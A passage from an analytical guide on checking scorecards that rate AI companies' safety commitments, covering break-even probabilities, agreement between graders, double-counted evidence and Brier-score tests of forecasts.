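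For the eight real companies, the break-even points show which places are secure:

| Company | Needs to match | Break-even probability | Probability used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Above 1, so impossible | 0.77 |
| Meta | Google DeepMind | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Microsoft | Meta | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Amazon | Microsoft | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| NVIDIA | Amazon | 0.75 | 0.50 |
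| Cohere | NVIDIA | 1.00 | 0.43 |

OpenAI ranks first because of one White House item. It got 25 of the 30, and Anthropic got 24. If OpenAI lost one, Anthropic would lead by 27.2 to 26.4. With two more items, Meta would move back ahead of Google DeepMind. Even if Cohere were certain to keep its promises, it would only tie with NVIDIA.

### Agreement between graders

If two careful people score the same company differently, small gaps between companies mean little. In the White House study, two of the researchers separately scored all 480 items, 30 for each of 16 companies (Apple joined the original 15 in 2024). They gave the same score on 363 items, or 75.6%.

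The researchers call this substantial agreement, but the figure slightly overstates how well the graders agreed. About 53% of the items ended up with a point, and two people assigning points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the graders' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. They disagreed on 117 items, or roughly seven per company, mostly because the promises were ambiguous and some companies published much more detail than others. The whole team then discussed each disagreement and settled on a score. The final scores are probably better than the first ones, but a one-item gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is still far too small to rank them.

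Agreement is harder to judge on the other scorecards. Stelling and colleagues revised SaferAI's scores until little disagreement remained, so the final scores can't show how far apart the graders started. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential. AI Lab Watch depends largely on one person's judgment.

On a scale with several steps, the average difference between two graders' scores is more informative than the share of identical scores, which treats a gap between 25% and 50% the same as one between 0% and 90%. The grader can also use the average difference to decide how far to move the probabilities in the sensitivity test. If two people's probabilities typically differ by 0.1, moving them by 0.1 is less arbitrary than moving them by 0.2. Five of the seven pairs above would still change places with the smaller move.

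### Evidence counted twice

The grader can find double counting by listing every score that each piece of evidence affects, then removing one piece at a time and recalculating. If removing a piece lowers both stringency and probability, the grader has to decide which of the two it should count toward.

In the table of eight companies, the stringency and probability scores rely partly on the same evidence. The White House researchers used companies' safety frameworks as one of their sources, so how detailed a company's documents are could raise or lower both scores together. This would tend to exaggerate the gap between the top and bottom of the table, and removing the overlap would require going back through the evidence for each item.

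SaferAI's governance scores could also be removed. Without them, Meta and Google DeepMind tie at 23% before any discount. After the scores are multiplied by the same probabilities, all eight companies keep their original order, but OpenAI's lead over Anthropic grows from 0.3 points to 3.8. Removing the whole dimension is crude, but it affects that lead far more than rounding any single score does.

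Double counting can also happen between scorecards, for example if someone averages SaferAI's framework scores with the Future of Life Institute's framework grades. The institute's graders work partly from SaferAI's criteria, so a questionable criterion could push both results in the same direction.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The last check has to wait until commitments come due. The grader should save a dated copy of the stringency scores, probabilities and fallbacks, and later record what each company did and how much protection people got. If a company keeps its promise and the safeguard fails anyway, the grader may have estimated the probability well but given the promise too high a stringency score.

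There is already some evidence that the White House scores would be poor forecasts for promises that require sacrifice. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were retreating from earlier commitments. Suppose a grader had used the White House scores to forecast whether each company would stand by its promise to pause, and counted every retreat as a failure. The Brier score for the four forecasts would be 0.59, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. This is a harsh test, because it includes only promises already known to have weakened and treats withdrawing a promise as equivalent to breaking one that has come due.

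Outcomes for these eight companies would be weak evidence about which scoring rule is best. The face-value and discounted rankings order only two of the 28 pairs of companies differently, and a third pair is tied at face value. Even if one rule got all three right, that could easily be luck. A better test would compare individual commitments across many companies, especially strict promises the grader expects companies to break and modest ones the grader expects them to keep, because the rules disagree most about those.
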